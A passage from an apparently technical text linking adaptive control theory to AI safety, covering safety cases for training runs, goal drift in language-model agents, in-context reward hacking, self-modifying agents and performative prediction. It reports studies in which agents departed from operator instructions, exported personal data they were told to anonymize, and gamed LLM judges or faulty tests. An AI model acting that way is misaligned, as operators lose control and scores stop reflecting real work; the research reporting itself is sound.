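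Because of emergent misalignment, regression tests should also cover subjects far from the training data. They should report individual failures as well as averages, and use the same judge and pass mark for the old and new versions. These tests won't catch a failure that nobody thought to test for, as happened with GPT-4o, so monitoring and a practised rollback are still necessary after release.

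### Training as a period of operation

When developers train a model to use tools by having it run programs, the model is already a controller acting on a plant during training. Developers who rely on pre-release testing can therefore no longer safely assume that the model can't do much harm until it is released. In 2026, models with tool access acted on outside computer systems during training runs and tests.

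OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence of dangerous hacking ability in OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold at that point while the company gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

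In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Using safety cases before deployment is not entirely new, since *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already covered decisions to develop a system, including training and fine-tuning.

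It is hard to make a safety argument for a training run because the controller changes at every update. If developers test the model after every 1,000 updates, they leave 999 versions untested between tests, and each of those versions may be using tools. Tests at the start of the run provide little evidence about the versions near the end. The argument therefore has to depend mainly on safeguards that work for every version, such as a network that blocks outside connections, credentials that give access to nothing valuable, and a way to stop the run that the model can't disable.

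OpenAI says it has strengthened the isolation of its research systems and expanded monitoring during training and tests that involve tools. For Astra, it also required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. That evaluation can keep a bad model from reaching more employees, but it comes too late to prevent harm during the model's training.

Smaller runs and limited trials can provide useful evidence, but they may miss problems that appear only at full scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Monitoring protects outside systems only if the model can be stopped in time. If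 a model takes one action per second and a reviewer needs ten minutes to respond to an alarm, the model can take 600 more actions before the reviewer stops it, unless the system pauses it automatically.

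## Adaptation without weight changes: context, memory and self-modifying agents

Even if a developer avoids fine-tuning and ships a model with fixed weights, the model's behavior may still change over time, because it also depends on what the model has read, written and stored.

### Fixed weights, moving state

In the stability proof for the scalar adaptive controller, the state included both the plant's $x$ and the gain $k$. The rule $u = -kx$ changes over time as $k$ adapts, but the equations for $x$ and $k$ together stay the same. In this sense, any adaptive controller with a fixed adaptation law is a fixed controller with extra state.

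A language model with frozen weights fits the same description. Its *context* is the text it works from when it produces its next output, such as instructions, earlier conversation and the results of tools. Let $c_t$ be the context and stored memory at step $t$, $a_t$ the model's action and $o_t$ what comes back from the outside world. Then

$$a_t = \pi(c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = g(c_t, a_t, o_t).$$

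Here $\pi$ is the frozen model and $g$ is the surrounding software that appends, summarizes and stores text. If the model picks its words partly at random, $\pi$ gives probabilities. The component is time-invariant if $g$ is also fixed and the engineer counts all of $c_t$ as state. If the engineer counts only the latest request, the same request will appear to get different answers on different days.

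This bookkeeping shows how little a test covers, though it doesn't make anything safer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{500{,}000}$ possible contexts of 100,000 tokens. Most are gibberish that will never occur, so the count exaggerates the problem, but tests that start from a short, clean context still sample only a small fraction of the plausible ones. Tests of the scalar controller have the same weakness. Under a steady push, the controller's gain $k$ took about 24 days to reach the unstable value of 188. A one-day test that starts at $k=0$ ends with $k$ at about 67, and an engineer could repeat it a thousand times without seeing a failure.

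### How a fixed network can learn

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the context, which researchers call *in-context learning*. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed one way a network could do this without changing its weights.

Take the job of fitting $y = wx$ to $N$ examples. One step of gradient descent from $w=0$ with learning rate $\eta$ gives $w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

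$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

A simplified *attention* layer, the part of the network that draws on earlier tokens, can compute the same sum. It compares the new input $x$ with each earlier input $x_i$ by multiplying them, then adds up the values $y_i$, each weighted by its product $x_i x$. With the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and $\eta = 0.4$, it predicts 6 for an input of 3. If the examples are changed to $(1,-2)$ and $(2,-4)$, it predicts $-6$ for the same input, with no change to its weights.

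When von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on small regression problems, the resulting weights matched this construction. They had left out a normalizing step that standard attention layers include, and they expected the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a second-order method instead of gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes another account, in which the network averages over the hypotheses that fit the context. It remains unclear which of these accounts, if any, describes a large commercial model during a long conversation.

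*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports the theoretical result that networks that read their examples strictly in order can end up running gradient descent with a step size that never shrinks, which doesn't guarantee convergence to the best answer. A more basic difference from adaptive control is that an in-context learner's update rule comes out of training, and nobody chose it to make a Lyapunov function decrease. The designer of the scalar controller chose its adaptation law, $dk/dt = \gamma x^2$, to make the proof work.

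### Robots that adjust as they walk

This kind of adaptation can be very useful. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, then ran it on a real A1 robot without further training. An *adaptation module* uses the robot's recent movements to estimate a short list of numbers that summarizes current conditions, such as the load and the ground. A *base policy* uses that list to choose the leg movements. When the robot steps from concrete onto sand, the list changes while the weights stay the same. The robot walked over rocks, pebbles, stairs, long vegetation, and slippery and soft ground.

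This is close to the identifier and control law of an indirect adaptive controller, except that training produced both parts and the evidence comes from trials instead of a proof.

*LocoFormer* (2025) goes further by using a single policy with a long memory to control robots whose bodies were not included in its training. After one change to a robot's body, the robot took a few unstable steps and then walked steadily. On a biped with no ankle motors, the policy failed its first trial and adapted only afterwards. The failed trial supplied the information it needed to adapt, much as the scalar controller had to let $x$ grow before its gain was high enough. Adapting only after a failure is acceptable for a small robot in a laboratory, but not for an aircraft, which would not get a second trial.

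### Goal drift in language-model agents

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reading their results. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart over time from the objective in its instructions. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio, with instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. Emails and news stories then encouraged it to pursue the other goal, but never ordered it to switch. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget invested according to the instructions, compared with a run without this pressure. If the share is 90% without pressure and 50% with it, the score is 0.4.

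The experiment covered four models with 20 random seeds. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the agent to pursue only that goal and ignore the other nearly eliminated this drift.

Agents had more difficulty returning to the emissions goal after temporarily pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens, and drifted only slightly because it failed to sell old holdings.

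The length of the history alone doesn't seem to cause drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the history with one token repeated to the same length, drift mostly fell. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behavior. Most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant, so they call the evidence only suggestive.

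Newer models drift less when they start a run from scratch. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and usually made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments.

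These results come from ten seeds in a simulated market, but they illustrate the augmented-state point because the weights and instructions were the same in both tests and only the starting context differed. A company that upgrades its model midway through a long job creates the same situation. Changing the instructions partway through may not help. When Menon and colleagues reversed the stated goal after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new one.

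Agents can drift from their instructions toward safer behavior as well as toward harm. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row, with a standing instruction to favor one value over another. In one experiment, the instruction was to save time by skipping a security check, while the code contained comments in favor of the check. GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the instruction to breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth task. This drift favored security, but the operator had still lost control of the setting. Under pressure in the other direction, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes exported personal data that it had been instructed to anonymize.

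Agents can also keep the right goal but become less accurate. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had models follow a hidden chain of links, one tool call at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight steps and 13% at sixteen. If every step had been equally reliable and independent, the sixteen-step figure would have been about 76% ($0.87^2$). The exact numbers are rough because most of the models were old, the task was artificial and some scores fluctuate, but testing only up to four steps would have missed this decline.

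### Reward hacking within a context

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without doing better at what the score is supposed to measure. It is usually discussed as a training problem, but an agent with fixed weights can also do it when it revises its work in response to feedback.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. A second copy of the model acted as judge, scoring each draft and suggesting changes. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. When another copy scored the same essays without seeing the earlier drafts, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when the writer and judge had seen the same history, but not statistically significant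 when they had seen different amounts of it. GPT-4 showed a smaller effect. Pan and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which a model that rewrote tweets to increase engagement made them more toxic.

*COBALT* (2026) finds that recent models still do a considerable amount of in-context reward hacking when they revise code in response to faulty tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that rewrote an agent's standing prompt to include words that an LLM judge scored highly. This raised the score without adding anything of substance. The judge also agreed with human labels only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories, compared with 80% on the 15 directories used to tune it.

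A rewritten prompt persists, so any exploit it contains carries over to later tasks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats weight updates, selection among outputs and prompt revision as three routes to the same failure, and freezing the weights blocks only the first.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, survey agents that change their own parts. They define a *self-evolving* agent as one that makes lasting changes to itself, guided by some measure of success, without human approval for each change. Its state $\theta_t$ has four parts: model weights, text such as prompts and memories, tools, and the code that organizes the work. After each period of activity,

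$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, \tau_t, r_t),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the record of what happened and $r_t$ is the feedback. Parts of the update rule $f$ may themselves belong to $\theta_t$, so the agent can edit the way it edits itself.

From this they argue that a safety guarantee verified at time $t$ covers only the version of the agent that existed at time $t$. The agent may have changed before anyone relies on the guarantee, so they call for continuous verification while it runs. They call this expiry "qualitatively new" because, in their view, it arises only when the gate that controls updates is part of the system being updated. It does not arise in static models, fine-tuned models with frozen checkpoints, or ordinary software whose updates pass through an outside gate.

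Adaptive control is missing from that list, and it is a counterexample. A stability margin measured when the scalar controller's gain is 6 no longer applies when the gain has drifted to 170, and the controller has no gate. Engineers have had this problem since the first adaptive autopilots. They responded by proving properties that hold for every gain the adaptation law could reach, instead of certifying individual gains.

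That answer holds only if the law stays fixed, and Lin and colleagues have a stronger case when it can change. Suppose the scalar controller could edit its own law and, after some misleading data, replaced $\gamma$ with $-\gamma$. The gain would then fall as $x$ grew, and the proof would no longer apply. We could still call the system time-invariant if we counted the program text as state, since the computer runs every program by the same fixed rules, but the proof would then have to cover every program the agent might write. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide such questions about what programs do.

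Classical adaptive control already covers certificates that expire, but it doesn't cover an update rule that can be edited. Designers choose whether to give an agent an editable update rule. If the agent can write notes but can't change the software that checks them, its update rule is fixed, though its state is much larger than a single gain and nobody has equations for it.

Lin and colleagues also warn that many small changes can together remove a safeguard even if no single change looks alarming. For example, if a reviewer accepts a drop of up to two percentage points in an agent's refusal rate per update, ten updates that each lower it by one point can lower it by ten without any objection. Comparing each version with the original as well as with its predecessor would catch the cumulative drop.

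*DoppelVet* (2026) tests this kind of comparison before an agent commits an update. It addresses updates that the agent's usual checker can't tell apart but that lead to different safety outcomes. Over ten generations of self-updates, comparing versions cut the share of runs with any degradation from 30.39% to 0.43%. This is a large improvement on a benchmark but not a guarantee, because the checker is itself a model.

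A stored memory can also become dangerous without its text changing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that safety measures have to track changes in what earlier information is allowed to influence. For example, an agent might save a customer's remark, "always refund these immediately", as a record of a conversation and later treat it as company policy. Checking whether the memory had been altered would not detect this problem.

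### What the available limits cost

**Resetting the context.** A reset returns the agent to conditions close to those of the tests, but the agent loses whatever it had learned. If an engineer reset the scalar controller's gain to zero every night, the gain would never reach the unstable value, but $x$ would jump above 3 after each reset while the gain recovered. A robot that adapted after a fall may have to fall again before it readapts. A reset also leaves files, sent messages and half-finished work in place, so the plant does not return to its starting state.

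Resets may not prevent every breakdown, either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports on Vending-Bench, in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business over very long runs. Every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered, and the breakdowns had no clear connection to the context filling up.

**Bounding the context.** Many agents summarize older text to save space, which is called *compaction*, and the summary can leave out a safety rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as not emailing anyone outside the company. The models never broke a rule when it was fully visible, but they broke it 30% of the time after compaction. Chen checked whether the summary had kept the rule in 81 of the compacted episodes. The models broke the rule in none of the 18 episodes where it had been kept and in 40% of the 63 where it had been lost.

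The summarizer mattered more than the model that acted on the summary. On company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 had a violation rate of 7% with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. A developer can therefore make an agent less safe by changing $g$, the software around the model, without changing the model. Chen's fix is to copy the rule back into the context after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero in the main tests, but it protects only rules that someone has marked, and Chen also reports cases where it fails.

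Shorter contexts can hurt accuracy too. In Mittal's experiments, each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by about half with a shortened one.

**Versioning memory.** If the developer saves each version of an agent's notes, prompts and tools, they can trace and reverse a bad change. But someone has to review the changes, and an agent that waits for review learns more slowly. A rollback also carries the switching risks described earlier. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* adds that anyone who claims recovery must state what it covers. Deleting a false note doesn't delete the tool the agent wrote because of it, or recall emails the agent sent.

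**Testing from long histories.** Testers can start an agent in the middle of a long run, as Menon and colleagues did. If 3,000 trials each begin with 100,000 tokens of history, the model must process 300 million tokens, a hundred times as many as with histories of 1,000 tokens. Reusing one history for many trials takes less computation, but the results then apply mainly to that history.

Longer tests expose more failures of some kinds but not others. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with limits of four and ten turns. With the longer limit, the unsafe rate for instability over long interactions rose from 62.9% to 80.0%, while the rate for drifting objectives stayed at 62.9%.

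Testers also have to choose the histories. Records from real use are the natural source, including runs that went badly and runs that an older model began. These records also go out of date whenever the model or its surrounding software changes.

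## The theory of models that change the data they are retrained on

When a bank's model rates a borrower as likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The developer then fits the next model to records that include the extra defaults. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls such predictions *performative* because they influence the outcome they predict. In control engineering terms, the model is a controller that changes its plant, the borrowers, and the developer builds the next controller from data about the changed plant.

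### From a model to the data it brings about

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters. The *distribution map* $D(\theta)$ gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. For the bank, it describes who applies for a loan, what they write on the form and how many of them default. The theory doesn't assume a fixed plant, since the data can change with the model, but it does assume that the map itself is fixed. Deploying the same model in March and in September therefore produces the same distribution of data.

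Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on a record $z$. *Retraining*, or repeated risk minimization, fits each model to the data that its predecessor brought about:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if its loss on its own data is as low as any model could achieve on the data that model would bring about:

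$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_O = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The test for stability holds the data fixed while comparing models. The test for optimality lets the data change with the model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, but the same math applies to loans. Suppose a bank lends to two groups, with $x = 1$ for group A and $x = -1$ for group B. The bank forecasts a default probability of $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, where $\mu$ is a real difference between the groups and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

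If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts that 75% of group A will default, and 75% do. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and 77% do. Its forecasts are further from the actual default rates, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because its more extreme forecasts make the outcomes easier to predict. It also causes more defaults in group A and fewer in group B than the stable model does.

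Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call these two ways of lowering the loss *learning* and *steering*. Learning fits the model to current data, while steering moves people toward behavior that is easier to predict. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data that reach the developer never contradict the model.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. The developer retrains on current data and sees whether the model changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking optimality would require knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce, and nobody has deployed those models.

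### When retraining converges

The main theorem uses three numbers. The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes:

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the records in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The *strong convexity* $\gamma$ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when a record or a parameter changes by one unit.

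Perdomo and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it from any starting point:

$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_S\rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{t}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_S\rVert.$$

Mathematicians call this a linear rate, meaning that every round multiplies the distance by at most a fixed factor less than one. If the factor is a half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

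Suppose two deployed models are a distance $r$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon r$, so the average gradient at any candidate model differs by at most $\beta\varepsilon r$ between the two data sets. The candidate that fits one data set best has zero average gradient on that data set (if it isn't at the edge of the permitted range), so its average gradient on the other is at most $\beta\varepsilon r$. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the best model for the other data set is at most $\beta\varepsilon r/\gamma$ away. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from every starting point, by Banach's fixed-point theorem.

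A model with one parameter shows that the condition is necessary. Suppose every outcome equals $1+\varepsilon\theta$ and the loss is squared error. The best fit is the outcome itself, so $\theta_{t+1} = 1+\varepsilon\theta_t$. For this loss $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the theorem requires a sensitivity below 1. The last row of the table shows a self-defeating prediction, such as a forecast of light traffic that attracts drivers. Its sensitivity is also 1.5, because sensitivity ignores the sign of $\varepsilon$.

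| Outcome | Successive models, starting from 0 | Stable model |
|---|---|---:|
| $1+0.5\theta$ | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 |
| $1+\theta$ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |
| $1+1.5\theta$ | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | −2 |
| $1-1.5\theta$ | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | 0.4 |

In the third row, a stable model exists, but retraining moves away from it. Proving that a stable model exists therefore does not show that retraining will reach it.

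Weak feedback doesn't guarantee that retraining converges if the loss lacks curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss $\beta y\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome $y$ is $\varepsilon\theta$. Unless $\theta$ starts at exactly zero, it ends up jumping between −1 and 1 forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't cover neural networks directly.

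Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender whose applicants adjust their finances to look safer. They used the records of 18,357 real people, but the applicants' reactions came from a formula. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the feedback was weak and diverged when it was strong. They also tried *repeated gradient descent*, which takes one small training step per deployment. It also converged under weak feedback, although none of the settings met the stricter condition under which they had proved it would converge. A system that fails the condition may therefore still be stable, but the developer has no proof that it is.

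### Retraining as a second, slower loop

The deployed model and the people it affects already form a closed loop. Retraining adds a second, slower loop, in which the model changes people's behavior, the behavior changes the records, and the records change the next model.

The data move by at most $\varepsilon$ for each unit of change in the model, and the next model moves by at most $\beta/\gamma$ for each unit of change in the data. The gain around this slower loop is therefore at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, and the theorem requires this product to be below 1. The microphone and loudspeaker howl when the gain around their loop is above 1, so that the sound comes back louder than it left.

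People often take time to respond, though. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, describe a model by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj in which only a share $\alpha$ of the data catches up with the current model in each round:

$$D_t = (1-\alpha)\,D_{t-1} + \alpha\,D(\theta_t).$$

In the one-parameter example, each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by $1-\alpha(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$ and an immediate response ($\alpha = 1$), the distance grows by 50% per round. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it grows by 5%, so it takes about 14 rounds to double. The loop is still unstable, but a developer who saw only six monthly updates might well dismiss the change as ordinary drift.

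Delay can, however, stabilize the self-defeating forecast in the last row of the table. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each round multiplies the distance by 0.75, so the model converges without oscillating. The algebra is the same if people respond at once but the developer moves the model only a tenth of the way to the new best fit in each update. Smaller updates can therefore stop oscillation, but they only slow a runaway loop.

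Sampling noise also carries over between rounds, because an error in one model affects the data for the next and so remains when the developer collects a new sample. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary confidence regions, which count only the noise in the latest sample, can miss the stable model much too often. This happened even in a system that routes requests among language models and learns from the responses it receives. In the one-parameter example with $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the accumulated noise is eventually 1.67 times as large as the noise from one round, so a nominal 95% interval contains the stable model only about 76% of the time.

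### Strong feedback and stable signals

On a video platform, the ranking may influence what people watch more than the videos do, so a theorem about weak feedback is of little use. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies this case. Suppose a model predicts how long people will watch each video, relative to the average. Let $f$ be the deployed model's predictions, and let $f^*$ be the *stable signal*, the part of watch time that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video. The mean outcome is

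$$s f^* + p f,$$

where $s$ is the strength of the signal and $p$ is the strength of the feedback. The developer fits the next model with a *ridge penalty* $d$, which adds $d$ times the squared prediction to the loss and so pulls predictions toward zero. The update is

$$f_{\text{next}} = \frac{s f^* + p f}{1+d}.$$

Retraining converges to $s f^*/(1+d-p)$ from every starting point if $|p| < 1+d$. The developer can therefore make retraining converge under feedback of any strength by choosing a large enough penalty.

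When $p = 1.5$ and $s = 0.2$, the only fixed point without a penalty is $-0.4f^*$, and deviations from it grow by half each round. A model that starts at zero moves to $0.2f^*$, $0.5f^*$, $0.95f^*$ and keeps growing without limit. With $d = 1$, deviations shrink by a quarter each round and the model settles at $0.4f^*$.

A model can fit its own data at a fixed point and still be a bad model. At the unpenalized fixed point, the model predicts $-0.4f^*$, and the mean watch time is $0.2f^* - 0.6f^* = -0.4f^*$, exactly as predicted. But this model ranks the best videos last. The platform therefore rarely shows them, few people watch them, and the recorded watch times match the model's low predictions.

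The penalized model fails the same test. When it predicts $0.4f^*$, the mean watch time is $0.8f^*$, twice the prediction, and retraining without the penalty would produce a different model. But the penalized model ranks the videos in the right order, so a platform that needs a ranking would want it. A platform that sells advertising by the minute would have to correct the forecasts first.

The penalty works much like leakage in an adaptive controller. It also requires similar prior knowledge, since a penalty of 1 is enough only while $p$ stays below 2. Hardt shows how to measure $p$ from two updates. Starting from zero with $d = 1$, the model changes by $0.1f^*$ and then by $0.075f^*$. The ratio of these changes, 0.75, equals $p/(1+d)$, so $p$ is 1.5. But if the signal or the feedback changes between rounds, the ratio no longer gives $p$.

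If only the ranking matters, the developer can instead rescale the predictions to a standard size before each deployment. Hardt proves that the model then converges to the direction of the stable signal for any positive feedback, unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. Convergence can be slow. With $s = 0.2$ and $p = 1.5$, reducing the error tenfold (measured by the tangent of half the angle between the model and the signal) may take 19 rounds, or more than a year and a half of monthly retraining.

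Hardt concludes that if a click is 90% the result of the platform's ranking and 10% the result of quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. This seems too optimistic for a real platform, because it depends on feedback being equally strong for every item. Suppose the quality of video A contributes 0.2 to its watch time and its feedback strength is 1, while for video B the numbers are 0.15 and 1.5. With $d = 1$, Hardt's formula for uneven feedback gives a final score of 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so the worse video ranks first. The stable signal is also whatever the model doesn't influence, which could be quality but could equally be the appeal of a misleading title.

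### Stability on average

Some systems have no stable model. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation app whose users crowd onto the recommended road and make the recommendation wrong. In an extreme version, the app forecasts congestion as a number from 0 (empty) to 1 (jammed). If the forecast is 0.5 or more, every driver avoids the road and it stays empty, but if the forecast is lower, they all take it and it jams. An app that starts by forecasting 0 and retrains on the latest day's traffic will then forecast 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. Perdomo and colleagues use the same rule to show why the theorem has to limit sensitivity. Cutoffs are common in practice, and near a cutoff a tiny change in a score can change what happens to a person.

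Farina and Perdomo get around this by looking for a stable *mixture* of models. They use *no-regret* algorithms. Regret, in this setting, is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. A no-regret algorithm keeps this difference growing more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, even if the data depend on its own choices. They prove that if the developer picks at random from the $T$ models the algorithm has produced, the resulting mixture is stable to within

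$$\frac{\text{regret}}{T}.$$

These results make no assumption about how people respond, so the feedback can be strong and can change abruptly at a cutoff. The loss does not have to be strongly convex either. Ordinary gradient descent qualifies when the loss is convex, and the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds.

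A controller can be stable in this sense while the plant continues to oscillate, as the road example shows. If the app refits its forecast to all past days instead of only the latest one, the forecasts run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approach 1/2, but the road still alternates between empty and jammed.

The guarantee also applies to the mixture, not necessarily to the latest model. A developer who relied on it as stated would keep early versions in use, and each would need its own safety evidence. Randomly switching between versions can itself be dangerous, as in the example of the two tanks. However, finding a single stable model may not be practical. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the problem is computationally hard in general once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1.

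Farina and Perdomo prove a similar result for environments that respond to the whole history of deployed models. On average, no single model would have done better than the sequence of deployed models on the data that the sequence produced. This comparison does not account for the different data that a single model would have produced if the developer had used it all along.

Several developers may also influence the same people. According to Farina and Perdomo, Narang and colleagues earlier proved convergence if the squares of the developers' $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ values add up to less than 1. If each value is 0.4, which is well within the limit for a single developer, the condition holds for six developers but fails for seven. No-regret algorithms remove this restriction too, but the stable mixture is then over joint histories. To reproduce this mixture, all the developers would have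 to go back to their models from the same randomly chosen round, which competing companies are unlikely to do.

### A stable model can still do harm

None of these definitions includes harm. Suppose a regulator publishes the chance that a type of bank will fail within a year. The forecast is $\tfrac12+\theta$, and because depositors react to it, the true chance is $\tfrac12+0.8\theta$. With squared error, the sensitivity of 0.8 is below the limit of 1, so the theorem applies and retraining converges to a forecast of 50%.

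Retraining leads to that forecast, yet its squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast the regulator could publish. The lowest is 0.10, which the regulator can achieve with two forecasts. If it forecasts a 0% chance of failure, 10% of the banks fail, and if it forecasts 100%, 90% fail. These two forecasts have the same error even though the second leads to nine times as many failures.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the data. This bound is useful when feedback is weak. For the bank forecasts, it is too loose to help, because it allows a gap of 0.8 and no possible forecast is more than 0.5 from the stable one. Farina and Perdomo also note known cases in which stable solutions have the highest possible loss.

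Convergence also doesn't limit the harm done before the model stabilizes. If each round halves the distance to the stable model and the developer retrains once a year, removing 90% of the initial distance takes more than three years. The developer usually can't verify the rate in advance, because measuring the sensitivity requires deploying different models and watching how people respond. In lending or medicine, that is an experiment on the people whose safety the argument is meant to establish.

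The theorem could still contribute to a safety argument. When its conditions hold, the distance to the stable model never rises, so this distance is a Lyapunov function for the sequence of models. If the developer could show that every model at least as close to the stable model as the starting model is acceptable, every model that retraining produced would be acceptable too. The certified regions of weights described earlier would not show this, because those certificates are valid only if the data stay the same for every model in the region. The developer would instead have to assess each model on the data it would bring about, including the harm to the people in those data.

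## Feedback loops observed in policing, medicine and generated text

The theorems on retraining assume a known rule for how people respond to a model, but developers don't know that rule. Researchers have measured parts of the rule in the field, mostly in policing, and have had to simulate the rest.

### Patrols that create the records that direct them

Police record a crime because somebody reports it or because an officer comes across it. The second kind of record depends on where officers go. If forecasting software sends patrols to the places with the most records, the patrols will find more crime there, and the next forecast for those places will be higher.

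PredPol, a company that sells such software, has published its algorithm. It divides a city into small squares and forecasts the crime rate in each one as

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i<t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the square's background rate. Each crime recorded at time $t_i$ raises the forecast by an amount that fades at rate $\omega$, and $\theta$ sets the size of the total effect. The formula treats recorded crime as if it were all crime.

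In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran this algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Estimates based on a national health survey showed similar rates of drug use across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. In the simulation, the algorithm targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

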